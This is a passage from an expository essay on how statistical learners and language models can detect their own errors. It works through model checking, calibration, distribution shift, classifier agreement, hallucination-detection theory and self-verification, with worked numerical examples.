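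The statistician George Box made this attitude part of a theory of scientific learning. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he distinguishes estimation, which means assuming a model and working out its unknown quantities, from criticism, which means checking the model itself. Box (1982) argues that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation but can't handle the most essential part of criticism, because its answers are always conditional on the model. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) conclude that statisticians should draw Bayesian inferences only after such checks have failed to discredit the model.

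Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend a method called the posterior predictive check. For the rain example, it would go as follows:

1. Fit the model to the 1,000 days of weather.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many other records of 1,000 days.
3. Choose a feature of the data, such as the number of days with the same weather as the day before.
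4. Compare the real record with the simulated ones.

The real record has about 800 such days, while the simulated records have about 500 and rarely fewer than 470 or more than 530. The model is clearly wrong, and the statistician can tell without having a better one. If the statistician had chosen to compare the total number of rainy days, the model would have passed, because the fitting had already matched that number. A program could check thousands of features automatically, but some would then look odd by chance, as in Mayo's example of 20 health measures.

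Gelman and Shalizi used such checks in a study of how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model gave each state its own level of Republican support but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the model showed a poor fit, so they let the effect of income vary by state. With this change, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, so they extended it again.

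Gelman and Shalizi argue that bringing such checks inside Bayes' rule by adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would be more than a small technical fix. Even if someone could calculate how probable the data are under that hypothesis, including it could greatly change the probabilities of all the others. The catch-all predictor in the experiment by Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty because the environment was so simple.

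A learner can check its own model, although the checking happens outside the model. The check on the rain forecaster uses only outcomes that the forecaster already had, so a program that both fits and checks models could detect this error without new information if it compared the right feature. It would still need a better hypothesis to repair the error. No check of this sort would expose a scale that always reads 2 kg too high, because the simulated readings would look just like the real ones.

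A forecaster can also find errors by comparing its probabilities with another forecaster's. Dawid (1985) proves in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts that pass the calibration tests must eventually agree. Suppose one forecaster keeps giving rain a probability at least 10 percentage points higher than another does on certain days. A critic can test both on just those days, and the share that turn out rainy can't match both average forecasts. Such disagreement means at least one forecaster is wrong, and comparing their forecasts with the outcomes can identify which.

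### Recalibration and what it can't add

Users can also leave the model as it is and correct its output with labels. They compare the model's probabilities with the correct answers on examples held out of training. If the model gave each of 500 held-out patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease and 100 of them had it, users can read its future forecasts of 30 percent as 20 percent. With 500 patients, the 20 percent figure is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way.

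The correction relies on future patients resembling the held-out ones and on the examples being reasonably independent. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, warns that surveys of this kind are useless unless people account for the connections between the questions. For example, if one faulty machine produced all 500 test results, the patients would provide much less evidence than 500 independent cases would.

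Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be of little use. Dawid notes that a forecaster who always states the base rate, the long-run share of rainy days, is well calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, helps show what this forecaster lacks. Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that it is the sum of two parts. The calibration score measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, so it is low when the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Lower is better for all three scores. The table applies them to four forecasters in the climate where each day has an 80 percent chance of repeating the previous day's weather.

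| Forecast after rain | Forecast after a dry day | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Recalibration removes the calibration part of the Brier score without changing the refinement part. The forecaster in the last row has its probabilities reversed, but once its users replace 20 percent with 80 and 80 with 20, its forecasts are as good as the best. The base-rate forecaster in the first row gains nothing, because its users would replace 50 percent with 50 percent. Foster and Hart describe a version that works day by day, in which the new forecast is the average outcome so far on days when the original forecaster gave the same probability. In the long run, the Brier score of the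 new forecasts is no worse than the original forecaster's refinement score, no matter what weather occurs.

Judging forecasters on calibration alone can also reward dishonesty, as Seidenfeld points out. Suppose it has rained on 6 of the 10 days for which a forecaster announced a 70 percent chance of rain, and the forecaster is now sure it will rain tomorrow. Announcing 70 percent again would improve the record by raising the share to 7 out of 11, while an honest forecast of 100 percent would leave it at 6 out of 10. The Brier score removes this incentive, because a forecaster expects the lowest penalty from stating the probability it actually believes. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares a perfect forecaster with one who always says 50 percent, both of them calibrated, and recommends testing experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

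Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster that meets a similar standard without looking at any outcomes. It must announce an upper limit for the next day's temperature that is correct 90 percent of the time. On nine days out of ten it announces a limit that no temperature could exceed, and on the tenth it announces one below every possible temperature. It is right exactly as often as required, but its forecasts contain no information about the weather.

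## Which errors can be found when nobody marks the answers?

Many learners never find out whether their answers were right. A hospital may run a diagnostic program on thousands of patients before anyone confirms a diagnosis, and few users correct a chatbot that gives a wrong date. These learners still receive some outside input, such as new cases without labels, the answers of other programs, or a large collection of true statements. Whether that input exposes an error depends on what can safely be assumed about it.

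### New cases without labels

Suppose a program diagnoses a disease from a single sign on an X-ray. At the hospital that supplied its training data, half the patients have the disease. The sign appears in 90 percent of patients with the disease and 30 percent of patients without it, so 60 percent of all patients have the sign. The program diagnoses the disease whenever it finds the sign, and its diagnosis is correct for 80 percent of patients.

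Another hospital then adopts the program, and there 84 percent of patients have the sign. The program can easily detect this distribution shift by measuring how often the sign appears. But it can't determine its accuracy at the new hospital without information about why the sign is more common there.

Perhaps more patients at the new hospital have the disease, but the sign still appears in 90 percent of ill patients and 30 percent of the others. Statisticians call this label shift. If a share p of the patients are ill, the sign appears in 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) of all patients, which equals 0.84 when p is 0.9. Or perhaps more patients have the sign, but 75 percent of those with it are still ill, as are 12.5 percent of those without it. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The table shows what each explanation implies for 1,000 patients.

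| Patients | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, ill | 810 | 630 |
| Sign, healthy | 30 | 210 |
| No sign, ill | 90 | 20 |
| No sign, healthy | 70 | 140 |
| Program's accuracy | 88 percent | 77 percent |

Both columns contain 840 patients with the sign and 160 without it. The program can observe only these counts, so it can't tell whether its accuracy has risen to 88 percent or fallen to 77 percent, however many patients it sees. The best repair also depends on which shift has occurred. Under label shift, most patients without the sign are ill, so the program should diagnose the disease in everyone, which would raise its accuracy to 90 percent. Under covariate shift, the same change would cut its accuracy to 65 percent.

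*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It considers someone who knows everything about the old cases, including their labels, and exactly how common each kind of input is among the new ones. This person can work out any given classifier's accuracy on the new cases if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one way for the new labels to depend on the inputs.

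Suppose two possibilities remain for how likely illness is given each input. Someone could build a classifier that labels an input "ill" if illness is more likely under the first possibility than under the second, and "healthy" otherwise. This classifier would be more accurate if the first possibility were true, so the inputs alone can't determine its accuracy. Without any assumptions, even 0 and 100 percent accuracy remain possible. Therefore no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under covariate shift will estimate 77 percent for the program above, which is wrong if the cause was label shift.

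Garg and colleagues nonetheless offer a method that often works in practice. If a classifier is right about 80 percent of a set of labelled examples, the method finds the confidence level that 80 percent of them exceed, say 0.7. If only 65 percent of the new inputs exceed 0.7, it estimates an accuracy of 65 percent. In tests on images and text with several types of shift, such as blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures and subgroups missing from the training data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

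The method assumes that confidence falls as errors become more common. That assumption fails when a learner has picked up a misleading correlation, as when the program learned to recognise the X-ray view instead of the enlarged heart. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves that certain regression models remain confident about new cases wherever such a correlation applies, so no fixed confidence threshold can pick out their errors there. Experiments with simple neural networks showed the same pattern.

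### Replacing one assumption with another

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) confirms that unlabelled cases alone are not enough. It considers programs that give a set of possible labels for each case. Such a program might have to include "ill" in the set for at least 90 percent of the patients who are ill, and "healthy" for at least 90 percent of those who are healthy. If both the inputs and their relation to the labels may have changed, unlabelled cases don't restrict what the new labels could be. To meet both targets whatever the new labels are, the program must include labels that may be unnecessary. In the extreme, it would answer "ill or healthy" for everyone, which is always correct but gives the doctor no information.

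Another approach is to collect two unlabelled sets of cases from the new setting, with different proportions of positives. The positives look alike in both sets, and so do the negatives. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a method that uses such sets and doesn't require identifying the type of shift, which it notes is generally difficult or impossible to do from unlabelled data.

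For example, suppose the new hospital has two clinics, and its managers know that 80 percent of patients at the first and 20 percent at the second have the disease. The sign appears in 78 percent of patients at the first clinic and 42 percent at the second. If a is the share of ill patients with the sign and b is the share of healthy patients with it, then 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.78 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.42, so a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. The disease therefore looks the same as it did at the old hospital. This calculation uses no individual diagnoses, but it does use two facts about the labels that the managers supplied.

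### Several programs that check each other

A hospital could also run several programs on the same patients and compare their answers. Suppose programs A and B give the same answer for 74 percent of patients, A and C for 66 percent, and B and C for 62 percent. These three figures can be enough to determine how accurate each program is.

The calculation assumes that half the patients are ill and that each program is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients. It also assumes independent errors, which means that when one program is wrong about a patient, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about the same patient. Two programs with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

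a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This can be rewritten as 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The quantity 2p − 1 measures a program's advantage over guessing. It is 0 for a program that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. If A, B and C stand for the three advantages, the accuracies follow in a few steps:

1. The agreement rates give A × B = 0.48, A × C = 0.32 and B × C = 0.24.
2. Therefore A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and A = 0.8.
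3. It follows that B = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and C = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4.
4. The accuracies are 90 percent for A, 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C.

In step 2, A could also be −0.8, because the square of a negative number is positive. The accuracies would then be 10, 20 and 30 percent. These fit the data equally well, because reversing every answer from all three programs would not change how often they agree. Something other than the agreement rates has to rule this solution out, usually the assumption that most of the programs do better than chance. The method also needs at least three programs. With only A and B, the hospital could not tell accuracies of 90 and 80 percent from accuracies of 100 and 74 percent, because both pairs produce an agreement rate of 74 percent.

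*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the method to diseases of unknown frequency and to programs that are better at recognising illness than health, or the reverse. It estimates the frequency of the disease from how the programs' answers vary together in groups of three. The errors in the paper's estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. The paper notes that even with the true labels, the error in the disease's estimated frequency could not shrink at a faster rate.

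### An error that every program shares

Now suppose that programs A, B and C all learned from the records of one clinic, whose diagnoses are wrong for 20 percent of patients, equally often in both directions. They have learned to predict the clinic's diagnoses, and match them 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. The agreement rates between the programs are still 74, 66 and 62 percent, because they depend only on the programs' answers, so the calculation still yields 90, 80 and 70 percent.

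Program A is right about a patient when it matches a correct diagnosis from the clinic or differs from a wrong one. If the programs' own errors are unrelated to the clinic's mistakes, this happens for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of patients, so the method has overestimated program A's accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Adding a better program doesn't solve the problem. Suppose program D learned from diagnoses that surgeons had confirmed, and it is correct for 90 percent of patients. It matches the clinic's view for only 74 percent, so the method estimates its accuracy at 74 percent.

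| Program | Source of its training labels | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinic | 90 percent | 74 percent |
| B | Clinic | 80 percent | 68 percent |
| C | Clinic | 70 percent | 62 percent |
| D | Surgeons | 74 percent | 90 percent |

The most accurate program ranks third of four. If the hospital weights the programs by their estimated accuracy, it will trust program A more than program D.

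The agreement rates sometimes show that errors are not independent. If they were 90, 90 and 80 percent, the same calculation would give one program an accuracy of about 102 percent, which is impossible. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) derives an evaluation method that can raise an alarm when programs' errors are correlated. But no alarm would go off for programs A to D, because their answers fit the assumption of independent errors perfectly if the clinic's diagnoses are taken as the truth.

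The dependence between judges' votes can also vary with the right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models that vote on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. In one situation it describes, the votes scatter when the right answer is no. When the right answer is yes, the judges nearly all vote the same way, usually for yes but sometimes for no. Each judge alone does better than chance. A method that assumes independence treats a large majority for no as overwhelming evidence that the answer is no, so it keeps making errors however many judges vote. A method with the correct model of how votes depend on the answer makes almost no errors with enough judges, because strong agreement in either direction is a sign that the answer is yes.

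### How agreement works with language models

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested how well agreement can replace labels. They gave 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, to nine small language models with up to 3 billion parameters each. They used a version of a method that Dawid and the statistician Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right answers from the models' votes, rates each model by how often it matches these estimates, gives higher-rated models more weight, and repeats these steps until the ratings stop changing.

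The models' combined answers were right 71.4 percent of the time when every model had equal weight. Weights estimated from agreement between the models raised this to 76.9 percent, above the best single model's 75.0 percent. Weights estimated from true labels gave 76.2 percent, which was not statistically different from the result without labels.

Agreement was a poorer guide to how often the models were right. Two other methods that estimate accuracy from the models' answers alone ranked the nine models almost perfectly, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by 10 and 14 percentage points on average. The models shared some of their wrong answers, which we would expect to inflate the estimates. In the clinic example too, the method ranks programs A, B and C correctly but gets all their accuracies wrong. Rozza and colleagues' own method was also overconfident, giving its chosen answers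 an average probability of 99.1 percent.

In theory, questions with three or more options can rule out the reversed solution, which treats the strongest models as unreliable. Models that get a question wrong will often choose different wrong answers, while models that get it right all choose the same one. Rozza and colleagues prove that this identifies each model's accuracy, even if every model does worse than guessing, provided that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. In practice, when each model gave a single answer per question, their method still had a reversed solution, which got only about 9 percent of the questions right but fitted the models' answers better than the sensible solution did. Their calculation avoided it because it started by assuming that each model was right 60 percent of the time. When they started from 30 percent instead, the calculation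 reached the reversed solution every time.

A similar method can search for individual errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a group of extra models to check one already in use. The method flags new cases on which the group tends to disagree with the original model, assigns those cases different labels, retrains the group with these labels, and repeats. On a set of wildlife photographs, it reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70 percent compared with existing methods.

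The researchers prove that the procedure works if the extra models meet two main conditions. They must usually be right where the original model is right, and where it is wrong they must either be right or disagree among themselves. The first condition is easy to meet, since all the models learn from the same labelled data. For the same reason, the extra models may repeat the original model's mistakes, which the procedure then misses, so it overestimates accuracy.

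### What disagreement proves

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. If two graders mark the same 100 yes-or-no answers and disagree about 30, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one grader has made 15 or more. If a company requires both graders to be at least 90 percent accurate, it knows that at least one has failed, but not which one or on which answers.

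In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) develops alarms of this kind and points out that disagreement between graders rules out some scores, whereas complete agreement rules out none. Two graders who agree about all 100 answers may both be right every time or both be wrong every time. An alarm based on disagreement can therefore prove that a grader is bad, but the graders aren't necessarily good if it fails to go off.

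Totals alone can reveal errors. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, the language model GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and declared only three ties. If eight of the pairs were really ties, GPT-4 missed at least five of them, whichever pairs they were. The eight is an assumption, so a full analysis repeats the calculation for every possible combination of correct totals and raises an alarm only if all of them imply a failure.

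### Answers that can't all be true

Logical relations between questions reveal further errors. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses data from NELL, a program that sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities, animals and rivers. Nothing can be both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, every cat is an animal, so there must be an error if a phrase is labelled a cat but not an animal.

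The researchers combined such rules with how often the classifiers agreed, and tested this approach on about 554,000 noun phrases and six classifiers. With seven categories that exclude each other, the gap between the estimated and true error rates was 34 percent smaller than with the best earlier method. With eleven categories linked by both kinds of rule, it was 38 percent smaller.

The rules can also distinguish a set of classifiers from the same set with every answer reversed. Suppose the classifiers place a phrase in one of the seven categories and reject the other six. Reversing their answers would place the phrase in six categories that exclude each other, which breaks the rules. There is therefore less need to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

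However, the rules reveal only errors that break them. If every classifier says that a certain lake is a river and not a lake, the answers are consistent but wrong. The rules are also outside input, because a person who knew something about cities and animals wrote them. They serve the same purpose as the assumption that two people's weights add up, which made it possible to find the fault in a bathroom scale without a known weight.

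### Learning from true examples only

Language models learn mostly from text that nobody has marked as true or false. If all of it were true, could a program use it to find out whether a model ever makes false statements?

The theory behind this question goes back to 1967, when the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied how a learner might identify a language from examples. Children hear many correct sentences but are seldom told which ones are incorrect. In Gold's model, a language is any set of sentences, and the learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the right one. A teacher presents sentences from the right language in any order, possibly with repetitions, so long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a candidate. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the right one. It doesn't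 have to know when it has reached that point.

Some collections of candidates are easy to learn. Suppose the sentences are whole numbers and the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the teacher is presenting the multiples of 6, the number 6 must appear eventually, and from then on the learner's guess is right.

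One of Gold's hard collections contains every finite set of whole numbers and, in addition, the set of all whole numbers. Suppose a learner can identify every finite set. A teacher can defeat it as follows:

1. Present 1 again and again until the learner names the set {1}.
2. Present 2 again and again until the learner names {1, 2}.
3. Present 3 until the learner names {1, 2, 3}, and continue in this way with every later number.

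The teacher might never present anything new, so the learner must eventually name the finite set of numbers shown so far. If the teacher's list goes on to include every whole number, the right answer is the infinite set, but the learner keeps returning to finite ones. A learner that settled on the infinite set would be wrong if the teacher then stopped adding new numbers. So no learner can identify every candidate in this collection.

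In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which collections are identifiable. Each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its sentences that no smaller candidate inside that language also contains. The learner must also have a way of finding the tell-tales. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale. The set of all whole numbers has none in Gold's collection, because any finite set of numbers is itself a smaller candidate. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that Angluin's condition fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are the ones a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

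### Detecting false statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Here, each candidate language is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. A detector receives true statements about the real world one at a time. For any statement, it can check whether the statement is true in a given candidate world and whether the model would produce it. The detector succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct answer to whether the model produces any false statements.

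Their main theorem is that such a detector exists for a collection of worlds if and only if the collection is identifiable in Gold's sense. A learner that can identify the real world can detect hallucinations by searching the model's statements for one that is false in that world.

Conversely, someone with a detector can use it to identify the real world. At each stage, they discard every candidate world in which any statement seen so far is false. True statements can never rule out a candidate that is too large, meaning one that contains all the true statements and some false ones. So for each remaining candidate, they also run the detector on an imaginary model that produces exactly the statements true in that world. If the candidate is too large, the imaginary model hallucinates, and the detector eventually reports it. From some stage on, the first candidate in the list that passes both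 tests is always the real world.

Gold's hard collection shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model produces every whole number. It never hallucinates if all whole numbers are "true", but it does if only a finite set of them is. A detector that works for every finite set must raise the alarm while the teacher keeps presenting 1, raise it again after the teacher has moved on to 2, and so on. In the end the teacher presents every number, so all these alarms were false, and the detector never settles on the right verdict. It has no way to distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't come up yet. (Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples as their example of a collection without a detector. This is a slip, since the greatest common divisor identifies them, but it doesn't affect the theorem.)

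Detection becomes possible if the detector also sees falsehoods labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues prove this for every countable collection of worlds, meaning one whose members can be arranged in a list. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false so far. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with its label. The theorem assumes that every statement eventually appears with the correct label, which is an enormous amount of outside input. The detector also can never confirm that a model is free of errors, because the next labelled falsehood might be one that the model would produce.

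Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who proved that for every countable collection of infinite languages, a program that sees only true examples can eventually produce new ones without error. The program can draw its statements from a small candidate language that lies inside the true one, so it doesn't need to know the true language's exact boundary. A detector needs to know that boundary because it has to judge statements that someone else chose.

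### How far the theorem applies to real models

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications mostly favour the detector, which has unlimited computing time, statements that are clearly true or false, and examples without mistakes. Real detectors have none of these advantages, so the researchers see their result as a strong sign that detection is even harder in practice. They also say the result holds if the examples arrive at random instead of in an order that an adversary chooses.

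In other respects, the theorem sets a stricter standard than a practical detector needs to meet. It requires the detector to succeed in every candidate world, including very implausible ones. It also counts a model as hallucinating even if only one in a billion of its statements is false. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the weaker goal of detecting whether the share of false statements exceeds some limit.

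If every candidate world contains either each statement or its negation, but never both, then no world is a proper subset of another. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and true statements alone are enough to detect errors. If a model outputs that the Rhine is longer than the Nile, the detector will eventually receive the statement that it isn't. Like the rule that no city is an animal, the negation makes a true statement evidence that another statement is false. Real text contains such evidence for many well-known facts. But nobody recorded when most people in history died, so a model that invents a date for one of them contradicts nothing in its training data.

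Several recent papers try to get around Gold's result by changing what the learner must achieve or what it sees. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) lets the learner name several candidates at a time. For Gold's hard collection, the two guesses "exactly the numbers so far" and "all whole numbers" are enough, because one of them is always right in the end. But this doesn't help a detector, because a model that produces every whole number is hallucinating if the first guess is right and not if the second is.

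Examples can help more when each comes with a record of the steps by which a machine recognised it as part of the language. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) both describe work in which such records make languages identifiable at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, a standard classification that runs from regular languages to everything a computer can recognise. In the hard collection, a record might show whether the machine accepted the number 3 after finding it on a short list or because it accepts every number. Ordinary text seldom comes with a complete record of how its author knew that each statement was true.

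The theorem also does not rule out detectors that are often right. A program that caught nine out of ten false statements would be very useful, even though it would fail Karbasi and colleagues' standard. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that their result is compatible with signals inside a model that predict its errors on average.

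## What can a language model tell about its own mistakes?

A language model in a closed loop has no labels, no new cases and no other programs to compare itself with. It can still answer a question several times, grade its answers and estimate the probability that each is correct. All of these signals come from the training that also produced its mistakes, so it isn't obvious that they can help correct them.

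### What computation can add

The data-processing inequality implies that no computation on a learner's data can add information about the world. A model whose training text never gave the date of a battle can't find the date by writing essays about the battle and rereading them.

But computation can reveal what the data already imply. Few people who see the number 8,633 could name its prime factors, 89 and 97, even though the number determines them. Finding them takes computation but no further facts. Standard information theory ignores that computation, so it treats the factors as known from the start.

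*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the standard theory a poor guide to real learners. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, without studying human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by that theory the finished program contains almost no information, although it plays better than any human. The researchers propose measuring epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, though the added structure need not be useful for any particular task. The rules also gave AlphaZero a reliable check on its play, which a language model trying to recall a date doesn't have.

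### Judging answers and producing them

It is much easier to check that 89 times 97 is 8,633 than to find those factors. If a language model is similarly better at judging answers than at producing them, it can improve its results by writing several answers and keeping the ones that pass its own check. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers after this selection minus their accuracy before it.

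Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time, and its check passes 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass. Accuracy is 64 percent among the answers that pass, compared with 40 percent among all answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the check passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

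In the general definition, the check gives each answer a weight w instead of a pass or a fail. If u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap for a single question works out as

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

The covariance in the numerator is positive when right answers tend to get higher weights, and E[w] is the average weight. In the example, the formula gives (0.32 − 0.5 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.24. The theory therefore assumes that a model's scores rise with the true quality of its answers, at least on average. It also assumes that the answers vary, since the covariance is zero if they are all the same. A model can calculate its own scores, but calculating the gap requires an answer key.

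Song and colleagues used answer keys to measure how much base models, which have only learned to predict text, gain by checking their own answers and selecting among them. On school mathematics, the smallest models generally gained nothing. With some checking methods, the gain relative to the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in training. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model produced a correct solution 8.8 percent of the time, and selection added 17 percentage points. Three smaller versions gained practically nothing, although checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers.

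On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained even one percentage point from checking its own answers, though the largest answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model has either learned such a fact or it hasn't. The models also scored their own work generously. On a scale from 1 to 10, every model gave its mathematics answers a 10 more often than any other score.

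### Shifting towards the answers a model rates highest

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes a related process called sharpening, which shifts a model's output towards the responses that the model itself scores highest. In the paper's main theory, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole response.

A language model may not produce its own most probable response because it writes one piece of text at a time. Suppose a model starts its response with "A" 60 percent of the time and with "B" 40 percent of the time. After "A" there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6 percent. After "B", one continuation has a probability of 90 percent, so that complete response has a probability of 36 percent. A program that always chooses the most probable next piece starts with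 "A" and misses this response. Sampling ten responses from the model and keeping the most probable one finds it about 99 percent of the time.

This works only if the best-scoring response is among the samples. If its probability is one in a million, ten draws won't be enough. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only draws and scores responses needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the best-scoring response. For some kinds of model, a method that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid this requirement.

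These theorems are about reaching the highest-scoring responses and don't show that those responses are correct. Huang and colleagues treat that as a separate hypothesis, which they tested on seven models and several sets of mathematics, science and logic questions. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat drawing a single response at random in every case, but it didn't always beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was weak at the task or because the score favoured short responses that left out the reasoning.

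Sharpening can make an error worse if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60 percent of the time and Canberra 40 percent of the time. After sharpening, it will name Sydney every time.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models often recognise facts they can't recall, so self-checking may help more with trivia than had seemed likely from earlier work. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained models from four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) at two sizes each, between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They then tested whether the models could produce each answer, accept it when someone proposed it, and reject a wrong one, using questions that did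 not appear in the training sentences.

Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, though one small Phi model never caught up. The loss, the error measure that developers normally watch during training, did not show when the gap opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

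Next, the researchers changed the facts and trained the models only on the new versions. The models began to produce the new answers and almost never gave the old ones. When asked to verify answers, however, they accepted both old and new, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The training data contained no sentence stating that the old answers were now false. Karbasi and colleagues' detector had the same problem, because true statements alone may not rule out a false one.

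Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on closing values of a US stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The table gives averages over the three subjects.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 percent | 82 percent | 83 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 percent | 78 percent | 56 percent |
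| GPT 5.4 | 45 percent | 82 percent | 64 percent |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 percent | 49 percent | 29 percent |

Tossing a coin would score 50 percent in each of the last two columns, whereas a random guess at a closing value is almost never right. Verification is therefore an easier test, and the difference between the columns overstates how much more the models can recognise than recall. With more reasoning before answering, GPT 5.4's recall stayed at 45 percent. The model accepted more of the right answers (90 percent) but rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (61 percent). We would expect this from the distinction between information and computation, since thinking for longer doesn't supply a missing fact such as a basketball score.

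Verification can still be useful to someone who has a candidate answer. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the right score in 70 percent of such disputes and only the wrong one in 2.4 percent. In the rest it accepts both or neither.

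The commercial models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. The researchers asked them about the weekly US song chart, where positions keep changing. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten.

These results may be consistent with the negligible gain that Song and colleagues found on trivia. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on wrong answers that the researchers had created, for example by changing a closing value by up to 2 percent, whereas Song and colleagues tested whether models could pick out their own wrong answers. That is probably harder, because whatever led a model to produce a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer. A model that is good at checking other people's claims may therefore still be poor at finding its own factual errors.

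### How sure models say they are

A model can also flag a possible error by reporting low confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work in which Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the word "True" when judging its own answer. Later researchers asked models for a percentage, and often found the percentages too high.

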